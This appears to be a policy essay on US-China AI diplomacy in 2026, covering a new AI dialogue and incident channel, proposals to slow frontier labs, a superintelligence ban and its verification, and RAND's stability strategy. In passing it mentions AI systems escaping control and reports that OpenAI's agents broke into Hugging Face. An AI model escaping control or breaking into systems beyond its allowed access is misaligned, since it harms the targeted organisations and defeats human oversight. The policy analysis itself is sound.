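The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first talks of the new AI dialogue in the United States in September, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

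In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel. An escaped AI system would be an obvious example of one that is. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Beijing might think the US government had attacked it. A quick message could explain what had happened and help both sides stop the agents.

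A call to a rival government would help only if someone there answered and believed the message. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common tests could eventually give them a limit both recognise. Gilad Abiri argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, that the US-China dialogue on AI should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

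Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump said there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks (Global Times, 2026). China's official account did not describe a specific mechanism for this (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

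After the summit, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety and would work on them together (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Trump may object to a global regulator but not to a deal between the two countries. Neither leader has said what the rules would be.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on renting advanced chips. China objected, but on 24 November it extended its pause on export restrictions for gallium and other minerals. Karl Mueller warns in the Perry World House collection that when a country's words and actions conflict, rivals tend to judge it by its actions. Chinese officials could take the chip controls as better evidence of American intentions than anything Bessent says in the dialogue.

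The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The two governments' announcements in September and November set no limits on how many chips either country can use, what its companies can train or when they can release a model, so either country could race to build superintelligence without breaking a promise to the other. According to VOA, no written statement included the leaders' understanding about human control of military AI.

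### Slowing the leading companies

Dario Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter favour slowing AI development rather than stopping it. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

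The main objection is that Chinese companies could use the time to catch up. If American laboratories are seven months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese laboratories keep their pace, the lead will disappear in 14 months. It would probably last longer than that, because Chinese laboratories learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. But Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead, so he would have to bring China into the agreement or stop slowing down before the lead ran out.

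American AI companies would probably want the government's permission before agreeing to slow their progress, because competition law generally forbids rivals from jointly limiting what they produce. A slower race could also protect today's leaders from new competitors, which gives outsiders a reason to doubt the leaders' motives.

Evaluators could start work before anyone settled these problems, although companies would still decide how fast to develop AI. The evaluators might notice if a company hid a dangerous result, and their experience would help governments design checks for a later treaty.

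### Banning superintelligence for now

Other people want to stop the race to superintelligence altogether. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. VOA reports that in November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

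A ban would end the race to build the most dangerous AI, and a government could support one even if it thought its own laboratories would win. People could keep using existing AI. The draft treaty described above, for example, would forbid large training runs but let data centres run services such as ChatGPT.

The draft treaty's biggest difficulty is enforcement, which would become harder each year as better methods reduced the computing power needed for a dangerous system. The treaty covers groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, but satellites reliably find only sites hundreds of times larger. To keep a ban working for long, governments might also have to restrict research into better methods.

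*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher says some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. An algorithm can fit on a memory stick, so a government that wanted to be certain that no one was breaking the restrictions might have to watch its scientists very closely. That could give it some of the powers over its citizens that people fear the race will bring.

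Supporters can reply that even a temporary ban would be useful. If tracking new chips delayed a dangerous project by even five years, researchers would have that much longer to learn how to control it. This is a good argument, but the parties would have to agree in advance on how the ban would end. Otherwise, each might secretly prepare to be the first to start again.

### Preparing for the race to continue

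Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes a strategy that doesn't depend on slowing down. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, so he thinks a sudden bid for total power is less likely than a long series of smaller dangers, such as AI-assisted terrorism or systems that escape control.

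Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he would also improve intelligence, keep investing in AI and make society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. He compares this to the Cold War, when peace depended on second-strike capability. He thinks MAIM reverses that logic because it relies on a constant threat to attack first.

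Frelinger and Mueller call their similar plan "AGI Rideout". It does not try to win the race or restrict its pace.

The main objection to both plans is that they let the race continue. Stronger power grids and better computer security would limit the damage from many accidents, but they might not help much against a superintelligence that nobody could control. Mazarr's plan includes work on controlling AI, but companies would still do that work while hurrying to keep up with one another. If the United States and China each invest enough to avoid falling behind, each may take the other's investment as a reason to spend more.

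Some of his protective measures would also make a later treaty harder to verify. He suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry so that a rival can't destroy them, but inspectors need to know where the chips are. Repairing software flaws and adding spare power supplies wouldn't hinder inspections, so governments could do both while tracking new chips and keeping a verified agreement possible.
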